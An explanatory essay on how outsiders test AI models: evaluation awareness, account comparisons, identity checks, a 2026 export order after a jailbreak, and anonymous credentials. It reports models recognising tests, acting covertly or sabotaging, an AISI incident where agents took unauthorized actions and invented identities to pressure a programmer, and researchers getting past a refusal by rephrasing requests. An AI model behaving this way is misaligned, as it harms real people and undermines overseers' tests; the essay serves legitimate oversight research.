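Researchers have looked in models' activations for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But the activations may only reflect differences between the two sets of prompts, not whether the model took a particular prompt for a test.

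Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations. None of their methods, including ten simple classifiers, worked reliably, so for now a tester can't count on them to detect whether a model recognized her test.

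The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues describe one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly. In another study they describe, such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The effect probably depends on the model and the task.

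Knowing it is being tested can also make a model look less safe, since it may behave worse if it thinks its actions have no consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

It can be hard to tell what a model believed, even after a thorough investigation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which AI agents had internet access and the providers' cyber classifiers were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. One agent invented several identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. AISI still can't say to what extent that agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

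A model usually receives the prompt but not the registration behind the account. Before Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, 29.5% of its responses to one set of jailbreak prompts included a remark that someone might be testing it, compared with 9.5% of its responses in conversations with real users. Those jailbreak prompts contain the same clues whether a registered tester or a stranger sends them.

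A tester can reveal herself in the prompt, though. When the researchers said at the start of a conversation that it was an evaluation, their trained model used the § symbol in 94.3% of its answers to a set of harmful requests, up from 5.0%. This measures recognition rather than behavior, but it is a good reason not to begin a test prompt with "I am a safety researcher". Registering carries less of this risk, as long as the provider doesn't pass the registration on to the model.

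Making the test more realistic helps more than hiding the tester's name. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI built a simulated version of Claude Code and gave it tasks taken from its staff's real work. Models found it hard to tell the simulated sessions from real ones, and the best model was right only 62% of the time. But models could still recognise a test when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because such opportunities rarely occur in real life and a more realistic setting can't fully hide that.

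A promising way to make tests realistic is to take real conversations, remove personal details and have the model under test write the next response. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism*, models then suspect a test about as often as they do in normal use. Outsiders seldom have enough recent conversations for this, while the provider has millions. A tester who works openly with the provider may therefore be able to run a more realistic test than an anonymous tester could.

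### Comparing two accounts

A tester can check whether her named account gets special treatment by running the same prompts from it and from an ordinary account. Investigators of discrimination have long used a similar method. They send two people who differ only in, say, race to ask about the same apartment, and neither reveals that it is a test. If the landlord offers the apartment to only one of them, that is evidence of discrimination.

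Suppose she expects the model to refuse 95% of harmful requests from her named account and 90% from an ordinary one. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power), and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of prompts she needs for each account is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the gap she wants to detect, so a smaller gap requires far more prompts. She would need about 13,500 prompts per account to tell 90% from 91%, but only about 60 to tell 70% from 90%.

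With 430 prompts, she would expect about 409 refusals on the named account and 387 on the ordinary one, leaving about 21 harmful answers on the named account and 43 on the ordinary one. The true gap in refusal rates could still be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

Several things can spoil the comparison:

- **Similar prompts.** The formula assumes that the results are independent. If she writes 43 versions of each of ten requests, she has much less information than 430 different requests would give her.
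- **Too few accounts.** With one account of each kind, a difference may come from their age, location or subscription. She should use several of each, and match them as closely as she can.
- **Changes during the test.** Hundreds of harmful requests may get an ordinary account flagged. She should alternate between the accounts, so that a model update affects both, and compare early results with late ones.
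- **Recognizable prompts.** If the provider stores the prompts from her named account, it can find the same ones on the ordinary account. To avoid this, she can write 860 different prompts and divide them at random between the two groups.

If she finds a clear difference after all this, she can conclude that the two groups of accounts got different treatment on those prompts during those days. That wouldn't show that the provider meant to deceive her, because an access tier or an automatic risk flag could have the same effect, and the provider may have documented both. To find the cause, she would have to change one thing at a time, such as the Daybreak setting.

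Finding no difference between the two sets of accounts is only limited evidence that the test is valid. Even with 430 prompts per account, the tester would miss a true gap of five points one time in five. The provider may also have recognized both sets of accounts. If the model itself detected the test, it probably did so on both, so the two results could agree and still differ from what ordinary users get.

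### Do the rules allow it?

The tester doesn't need a false name for this, because a colleague can send the prompts from his own ordinary account. If the prompts are harmless, such as legitimate security questions sent to measure how often a model refuses them, the test itself need not break any usage policy. If they are jailbreaks, Anthropic could ban both her and her colleague unless they have permission that covers both accounts.

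Online tests for discrimination often require false identities. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to check whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminate, although the sites' terms prohibited false information. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Because the planned research wasn't criminal, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protected it.

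The ruling helps researchers, but it comes from a single trial court and concerns criminal law. It doesn't stop a company from closing researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

Account closures can end a covert test early. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an audit that used automated accounts posing as ordinary users. TikTok banned five of them toward the end of the study and another 15 afterward. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit. They suspect this was partly because a badly configured connection made some accounts appear to be in the wrong country. TikTok has good reason to remove fake accounts, and it couldn't easily tell the audit's accounts from those used in a manipulation campaign.

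Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors disguise themselves so that they are harder to recognize. On an AI platform, this could break the terms of service and would look like the concealment that Anthropic's investigators treat as suspicious. A tester with something to lose would do better to ask for permission first, even though the provider will then know that a test is coming.

### Which tests work from a named account

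Whether attribution spoils a test depends mainly on what the tester wants to conclude.

| What she wants to find out | Is a named account good enough? |
|---|---|
| Whether the provider's software has a security flaw | Yes, if she tests the same servers that customers use |
| What the model can do without safeguards | Yes, and she usually needs the provider's help |
| Whether a particular jailbreak works | Yes, if her account has at least the ordinary safeguards |
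| How often the model refuses strangers | No, unless she also checks ordinary accounts |
| Whether the provider treats users fairly when it warns or bans them | No, because it may treat a known tester differently |
| How the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test | Her name matters little, but realism matters a lot |

In a registered test, finding a flaw is stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a registered tester jailbreaks a model through safeguards at least as strict as everyone else's, the provider can't dismiss the result on the grounds that it knew who she was. If she tries for a month and fails, the safeguards may be good, or her account may have had stricter safeguards than other accounts. A provider that wants people to believe its good results should therefore let testers repeat at least some of their work from accounts it can't identify as theirs.

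## Who is excluded or exposed when testers must give their names?

Registering is mostly paperwork for a tester at a large American security firm. Her employer applies for her, and its lawyers can deal with any complaint that follows. Registering is harder or riskier for freelancers, for people whose nationality or address counts against them, and for anyone whose government or employer might want to read their prompts.

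### Testers without an organization

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets an independent researcher apply for more than its lowest tier. As of October 2026, Anthropic offered individuals only Defense Access. In November, OpenAI accepted individual applications only for Daybreak Blue, though it said some individuals might have more access as an exception. Both programs require a paid plan and an identity check, and OpenAI also requires a hardware key.

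These tiers don't cover all of a bounty hunter's work. Anthropic's software bounty, for example, requires "a working proof of concept", a demonstration that somebody could exploit the flaw. Defense Access covers checking whether a suspected flaw is real, which may be enough for a simple bug, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. In OpenAI's August test, Blue barely changed how often the models completed advanced offensive tasks. A freelancer could start a company to qualify for more access, but Anthropic expects a small testing firm to have a year in business and two certified testers.

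The identity check excludes some people. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical, unexpired government photo ID and a phone with a camera. The check doesn't accept digital IDs, photocopies or temporary paper documents, so a refugee who has only a temporary paper ID can't pass.

Testers who never apply for special access may face the same check. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, and lets Anthropic ask some users for an ID and a selfie, from which the system makes a facial template. A spokesperson said this applied to a small group whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to keep their accounts. People who test jailbreaks are likely to have their accounts flagged, so a tester who opened an account under a pseudonym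 may have to choose between keeping it and protecting her privacy.

Anthropic responds that its requirements rise with the level of access. This is partly reasonable, because a lone researcher has no colleague to notice a stolen laptop or question a strange request. But belonging to an organization doesn't guarantee security either. The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly got in partly through a contractor at a company with access.

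### Testers in the wrong country

Most of the good-faith conditions in Anthropic's bounty policy of May 7, 2026 concern a researcher's conduct, but one requires that she not "reside in any country that has been sanctioned by the United States Government". A researcher in Tehran who follows every other rule still loses the presumption of good faith. The clause doesn't specify whether it means only countries under a broad embargo or any country where the United States has sanctioned particular people and industries.

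The risk of forced access is one of Anthropic's grounds for rejecting applications to the Cyber Verification Program. She can't do anything about that risk either, because it comes from her government's power over her.

Providers have good reasons for some of this exclusion, since US sanctions law restricts whom they may pay and serve, and a government could force an honest researcher to share a login. But it also makes it harder to find safety problems. Someone in Iran is better able than most Americans to notice that a model gives dangerous answers in Persian, yet is among the people least able to test it openly.

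### The order of June 12

In June 2026, the US government made nationality a condition of access. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners.

On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

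A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or to "any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included its own foreign employees. Under export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone other than a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore barred a British tester in Boston on a work visa but not a British colleague with a green card.

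Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

To keep serving only the people the order allowed, Anthropic would have needed the immigration status of everyone using a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An ordinary identity check would not have provided this. Anthropic accepts driver's licenses, which US states also issue to many foreigners, and a British passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card.

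### Was there a jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report because Anthropic asked for her opinion, and she describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones, and asked them to review it for security issues. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work and involved no bypass.

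Anthropic describes the finding slightly differently, as a borderline case in which the technique unlocked one behavior that Fable blocks as a precaution. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and chose Moussouris as a reader, but the comparison with other models is strong evidence because other companies could repeat it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, but most of them hadn't read the report. Amazon's researchers probably did get around a safeguard, and what they got was probably available elsewhere.

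The administration thought Anthropic didn't take the risk seriously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official says that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The White House had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing to be threatened.

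According to Fortune (2026), Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations, and that it already prohibited use from within China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed it, and said the law did not require such a review. Asked about the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from the center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

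### How access came back

The government restored access to named organizations first. In a second letter on June 26, it allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

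Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so the settlement made work harder for testers too. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks, but it didn't announce a nationality check.

The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable's users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that enough answers would let a rival train a copy. A company sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

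### From identity check to border control

The June episode gives testers a new reason to worry about verification. If Anthropic had held reliable records of nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off foreigners and keeping many of its American customers. The American security leaders who signed the open letter would have had less to complain about, and foreign testers might have waited longer for access. This is speculation, but the order of events supports it. A foreigner on the staff of an approved US company could use Mythos again on June 26, while an independent tester abroad had to wait for Fable until everyone got it.

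But the same facts also give companies that want to avoid a repeat a good reason to collect users' nationalities. Because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, American hospitals and banks lost a defensive tool for more than two weeks over a rule that wasn't aimed at them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig soon advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality.

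Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are and to meet its "legal and safety obligations". Complying with an export order is a legal obligation. A tester who hands over her passport to show that she isn't a criminal may therefore be giving Anthropic the record it would use to exclude her under a later order, even if the company never intended this. An Anthropic spokesperson said the new privacy policy had nothing to do with the Fable order, and the published evidence doesn't contradict that.

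Another order is possible. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't voluntarily share new models with the government, as the president's June executive order asks. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*.

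### Prompts with a name attached

Moussouris gave her opinion under her own name, as a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. Within days, Axios reported that the administration viewed the security expert Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat". The reports don't describe any punishment beyond the label, but a researcher who depends on government contracts might still hesitate to sign a similar review.

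A jailbreak tester's account may contain hundreds of requests for malware and nerve agents, which look alarming to anyone who hasn't seen her test plan. If the account is in her name, anyone who obtains the log can trace those requests to her.

Governments do obtain such logs. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of those cases. In the first half of 2026 it received 146. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620 over the same period. These numbers are small for a service of OpenAI's size, so the typical tester runs little risk, but the risk may be higher for a dissident whose government already has a reason to look for her.

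The providers answer that they don't hand over data to anyone who asks. Anthropic requires valid legal process except in emergencies, and says it will usually notify the user. OpenAI's policy for government requests, in force since January 2026, also requires the legal process to be consistent with international human rights norms, which gives the company grounds for refusing a repressive government. For demands in civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate. Notification gives the tester time to find a lawyer, unless a court forbids the company to notify them.

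National security demands are harder for outsiders to track. Anthropic publishes the number a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

An employee who suspects that her company's hiring assistant discriminates against older applicants may want to collect evidence before she complains. But the new systems for customer-controlled storage alert the customer's own staff, so her employer may learn about her tests before a regulator does. The company could fairly say that it is responsible for what happens on its account. If she tests from a personal account instead, she may not be able to reach the company's internal system.

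### When the identity checker leaks

The techtipsy engineer who refused to send Anthropic a passport worried that it might leak. On September 1, 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a new criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses. The author, Brian Krebs, found his own license among them. He asked friends and relatives for permission to search for theirs, and all nine whose licenses turned up had been traveling on or near the date stamped on the scan. Several had rented cars from Hertz, which led him to IDScan.net, a company that checks IDs for Hertz and other businesses.

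IDScan.net confirmed a breach three days later. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the intrusion from April 4 to September 2. The company knew of no misuse of the information. A researcher whom Krebs interviewed was more worried about people who are hiding from an abusive partner or living under a new identity in witness protection, because they can't change their faces.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a different company, Persona. In February 2026, researchers found 2,456 Persona files exposed on the internet. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reports that these were program code. Persona says they came from an isolated test environment and exposed no personal data, so this was much less serious than the breach at IDScan.net. But the code revealed 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists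 and searching for bad press in categories such as terrorism and espionage. Persona says none of its customers uses all of them. A tester who has appeared in news stories about hacking would want to know which checks Anthropic and OpenAI use.

Breaches of identity-check data are fairly common. *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) summarizes a count by Mysterium VPN of 88 cases since 2011 in which such data was breached, exposed or sold. In 41 of them, the leak included the documents, selfies or fingerprints themselves. One leak, through a support contractor, exposed about 70,000 government IDs of Discord users who had challenged decisions about their age. Mysterium VPN sells privacy software and benefits from alarm about breaches, and its count leaves out the checks that went safely. The cases still show that using a specialist firm doesn't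 remove the danger.

Anthropic replies that Persona encrypts the IDs and selfies and holds them on its own systems, and that Anthropic doesn't copy or store the images. A thief would therefore have to break into both companies to get a tester's passport and her prompts. The separation gives her less protection from a court, which could order both companies to produce what they hold.

### Anonymous reports and anonymous tests

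Software security has long accommodated people who won't give their names. In 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires civilian federal agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. The policy must state that people may report anonymously. Agencies may not demand personal information or limit testing to vetted, registered people or to US citizens. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 also requires member states to let people report vulnerabilities anonymously to a national coordinator.

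The reasoning is that an agency can check a report without trusting the person who sent it. If someone writes that a web address reveals tax records, the agency can open the address and look. Rejecting the report because it is unsigned would leave the flaw in place for the next visitor, who may be a criminal.

Fear also keeps some researchers from reporting flaws. A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed about 400 security researchers for *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents were volunteers describing what they might do, and the question was about legal action rather than giving their names. The survey supports the weaker claim that legal fear is widespread among researchers, and a researcher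 whom a company can't identify has less to fear.

These rules carry over to AI only in part. They cover tests of an agency's own systems, so the nearest equivalent is looking for a jailbreak or a bug in Claude's website. A program that unlocks exploit-writing is different because the provider gives the tester something dangerous, and checking the result afterward won't show what else she did with it. Anthropic writes that "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it", and that argument is hard to fault for this kind of access.

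Reporting a jailbreak anonymously doesn't make the test anonymous. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports by email, and a tester could send one from a new address, but she had to try the jailbreak on Claude first, from an account. If Anthropic still has the logs, it can search them for the wording in her report and find out who used it. A federal agency has server logs too, but they may show only a network address. Accepting anonymous reports therefore protects an AI tester much less than it protects somebody who finds a flaw in a government website, unless the provider also promises not to search its logs for the tester.

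Some of the best-known jailbreakers use pseudonyms. The most prominent, Pliny the Liberator, publishes jailbreaks for new models soon after their release. In May 2024, Pliny released Godmode GPT, a version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in, and OpenAI quickly removed it for violating its policies. In February 2025, Pliny announced progress through the levels of Anthropic's public challenge to break its new classifiers. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that a bug in the challenge page had let Pliny advance without a real jailbreak.

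The researcher who publicized Persona's exposed files goes by Celeste. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote to her within days to thank her for pointing out the mistake and to explain the company's side, according to emails published on vmfunc.re. He needed an address where she would answer and a reason to take her seriously, and her blog post gave him both.

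## Can testers be accountable without giving the provider their names?

A provider rarely needs a tester's legal name. It only has to recognize her next request to restrict her account, and it can ask how her jailbreak works if it has an address where she will answer. It needs her name mainly to sue her or report her to the police.

Several designs therefore let a provider recognize or approve a tester while a third party holds the tester's name. Another gives the provider the name and protects the tester's independence with a contract. The table includes two versions of anonymous credentials because they affect monitoring very differently.

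| Design | Who knows her name? | Can the provider link her requests? | Who can trace abuse to her? | Who might face pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty platform | The platform | Yes, through her handle | The platform | The platform, which earns its money from the companies |
| University or nonprofit | The institution | Only if each tester has her own key or identifier | The institution | The institution, and through it all its testers |
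| Single-use anonymous tokens | The issuer, which can't connect her to her requests | No, unless the content gives her away | Nobody | The issuer, though it has little to reveal |
| One pseudonym per provider | The issuer | Yes, but not with her requests to other providers | Nobody, unless the design includes a way to disclose the name | The issuer and anyone able to disclose the name |
| Named assessor | The provider, and often the public | Yes | The provider | The assessor and her employer |

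### A platform that keeps the name

HackerOne already does part of what is needed to hold testers accountable without giving the provider their names. It forwards mail to the testers in Anthropic's bounty programs, and Anthropic's logs show their handles. If Anthropic's classifiers flag 150 requests from one handle, Anthropic can suspend that tester or ask HackerOne to pass on a question without learning who the tester is.

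Anthropic's programs don't fully separate testers' names from their handles. Anthropic promises not to disclose a researcher's name and contact details, which suggests that it sometimes has them. Jailbreak testers also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and people normally sign those with their legal names. For a cleaner separation, HackerOne would have to sign the agreements with testers itself, pay them, and assure Anthropic that it had checked who they were.

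A tester would then have to trust HackerOne with her name. But bounty platforms are paid by the companies whose systems the testers attack. If Anthropic demanded kestrel's name after an embarrassing publication, HackerOne would have to choose between one tester and a large customer. A written list of the grounds for disclosure, agreed in advance, would make it easier for HackerOne to refuse.

A handle also becomes less private with use. Testers build their reputations under their handles, and if kestrel gives even one conference talk under that name, every provider can find out who she is.

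### A university that vouches

Longpre and colleagues wanted universities, government bodies or civil society organizations to decide who may test, partly because of concerns about favoritism. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programs, and applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing.

Under the proposal, each partner institution would have its own API keys. It could authorize testers without asking the provider about each one, and in return would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research by acting as a trusted intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data. For a pilot, Longpre and colleagues suggested the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which AI companies already gave researchers credits.

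If a university vouches for 40 testers who all share one key, the provider can cut off all 40 over one tester's misuse, just as it can cut off a whole chatbot company that doesn't use safety identifiers. The university can prevent this by giving each tester her own key or a scrambled identifier and keeping the list of names itself. The provider can then block one tester, and only the university can look up who she is.

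Even then, the university's administrators know that everyone could lose access after a serious incident, so they may turn down the tests most likely to annoy the provider. A provider could silence a critic without banning her by telling her university that the partnership was under review. A government could do the same by threatening the university's grants.

The provider also chooses its partners. Longpre and colleagues warned that companies might pick only a few institutions or leave out their critics, which would shift favoritism from individuals to institutions. They wanted the national research program to help form a broader network, including academic organizations abroad and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons.

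The providers' current security programs give organizations little scope to vouch for outside testers. OpenAI forbids its customers to pass Daybreak on to third parties, and Anthropic expects an outside testing firm to submit its own application. A university could therefore apply on behalf of its own security team, but it couldn't extend that approval to independent researchers it trusts.

### Signing a message without seeing it

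The platform and the university each keep a list connecting names to accounts, which a thief or a court could obtain. Anonymous credentials can remove the need for such a list. One of the basic techniques is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in 1982 for electronic payments. It works like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature is copied onto the document inside, which the signer never sees.

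In AI testing, an issuer would check a tester's identity and sign tokens for her. When she redeems a token with the provider, the provider can tell that the issuer approved her, but not who she is.

Here is an example with small numbers. The issuer publishes a modulus, 33, and a public exponent, 3, and keeps its private exponent, 7, secret. Everyone replaces any result of 33 or more with its remainder after division by 33. The tester wants the issuer to sign the message 4, which represents her token's serial number.

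1. She picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and raises it to the public exponent, which gives 8. She multiplies her message by this and sends the issuer the result, 4 × 8 = 32.
2. The issuer checks that she is an approved tester and raises 32 to its private exponent. The remainder of 32⁷ happens to be 32 again, so it sends back 32.
3. She removes the blinding by dividing by her factor, 32 / 2 = 16. Her token now consists of the message 4 and the signature 16.
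4. The provider raises the signature to the public exponent. 16³ is 4,096, which leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 33. This matches the message, so the signature is valid. The provider records the serial number so that nobody can spend the token again.

The tester can remove the blinding because the two exponents undo each other. The issuer raised 4 × 2³ to the seventh power, which gives 4⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves the same remainder as 2. Dividing by 2 leaves 4⁷, whose remainder is 16. This is the same signature the issuer would have produced if the tester had shown it the 4.

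Even if the issuer and the provider compare records, they can't use the numbers to link this token to this tester. The issuer has a record only of receiving 32 from her, and someone with the message 19 and the blinding factor 5 would also have sent 32.

Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use this to work out the private exponent, but the modulus in a real key typically has more than 600 digits. Real systems also transform the message before signing it, which prevents forgeries that would be easy if they signed bare numbers.

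Apple has used this kind of token for AI since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute system runs AI features on Apple's own servers, and when an iPhone sends it a request, the phone includes a single-use credential based on blind signatures. Apple can check that the request is valid without tying it to a user, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. However, Apple designed this to protect ordinary users, not to give testers access to dangerous capabilities.

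### Why a stable pseudonym fits better

Single-use tokens protect privacy because each request could have come from a different person. This also defeats any monitoring that depends on linking requests. Suppose somebody gets 300 tokens and uses them to ask 300 harmless-looking questions that add up to a plan for an attack. The provider receives 300 approved requests from what could be 300 people, so it can't recognize the pattern from the accounts. It also can't ban the sender, because blocking a used token has no effect. The issuer can limit how many tokens each person gets per day, but that only slows the attacker down.

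A pseudonym that stays the same at one provider and differs between providers suits testing better. The tester's device holds a secret that the issuer has certified without seeing it. Her software combines this secret with the provider's name in a one-way function, which always produces the same pseudonym for Anthropic and a different one for OpenAI. She also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret.

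Anthropic can now compare Monday's requests with Wednesday's, count the flags and suspend the pseudonym. OpenAI can do the same with its own records, but the two companies can't match their pseudonyms for the tester to each other. If Anthropic bans her, she can't return under a new name, because her secret produces only one pseudonym for Anthropic.

This works only if each person can get just one credential. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" with this limit. They were mainly concerned that AI would make it easy to run many convincing fake accounts. Such a credential shows that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who, and it gives its holder a separate pseudonym at each service. World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, issues a credential of this kind to people who let it scan their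 irises.

A personhood credential could stop one attacker from opening fifty test accounts, and testers wouldn't have to show the provider a passport. But it shows only that the tester is one person, not that she is competent or has permission to test. To replace the vetting for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a credential would also have to prove something like the tester's employment at an accredited testing firm.

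Each fact a tester proves about herself narrows down who she could be. Anthropic allows an organization at most 25 users in Specialized Access, so a tester who proves that she belongs to a particular organization's approved team must be one of at most 25 people. Her colleagues, and perhaps the provider, could guess who she is from her working hours and the systems she asks about.

The credential also doesn't hide anything else she sends. If she pays with her own card or pastes in a document containing her name, the provider can connect the name to everything she has done under that pseudonym. With single-use tokens, the same mistake might expose only one request.

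### Revealing the name after abuse

A pseudonym lets a provider ban somebody who has extracted instructions for a nerve agent, but it doesn't help the police find that person. One compromise is conditional disclosure, an optional feature of a credential system that Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published in 2001. When a tester registers her pseudonym, she also supplies her identity in encrypted form, with a proof that she has encrypted the right one. A trustee holds the key and can decrypt her identity if she breaks the agreed rules.

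The cryptography can guarantee that the name is correct, but people have to decide whether the tester's conduct justifies revealing it. Automated flags would be a terrible basis for that decision. In the earlier invented example of a provider with a million accounts, the classifiers flagged 180 attackers and 2,798 other people. If a trustee revealed the name behind every flagged account, about 94% of the people exposed would be innocent, and their exposure, unlike a mistaken ban, couldn't be reversed.

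A court could also order the trustee to reveal a dissident's name, and a thief who copied the key could decrypt every name. Splitting the key among three organizations in different countries, so that any two must cooperate to reveal a name, can reduce the risk. Requiring all three would protect testers better, but then one organization that refused or went bankrupt could block a legitimate investigation.

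Even a well-protected key doesn't help testers if the rules for disclosing names change. A trustee might at first disclose names only after attempts to build a weapon, then add copyright infringement or "reputational harm" to the grounds. Testers should insist that new grounds apply only to future tests. It would also help if the trustee gave the name to a court or the police instead of the provider, since the provider can already ban the pseudonym and might want the name mainly to sue.

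### Named assessors with a contract

Some tests require so much access that hiding the tester's name is unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. The provider would then know who they are, so their independence would have to come from their contract and other sources of income.

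Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on October 15, 2026. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, get "employee-like access" and publish the results of their risk assessments. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The terms vary, even between assessors working with the same company.

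| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Six weeks, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within predefined categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
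| Delay | METR published an assessment of October 2026 on November 5 | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| Veto | None over the findings | Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models |

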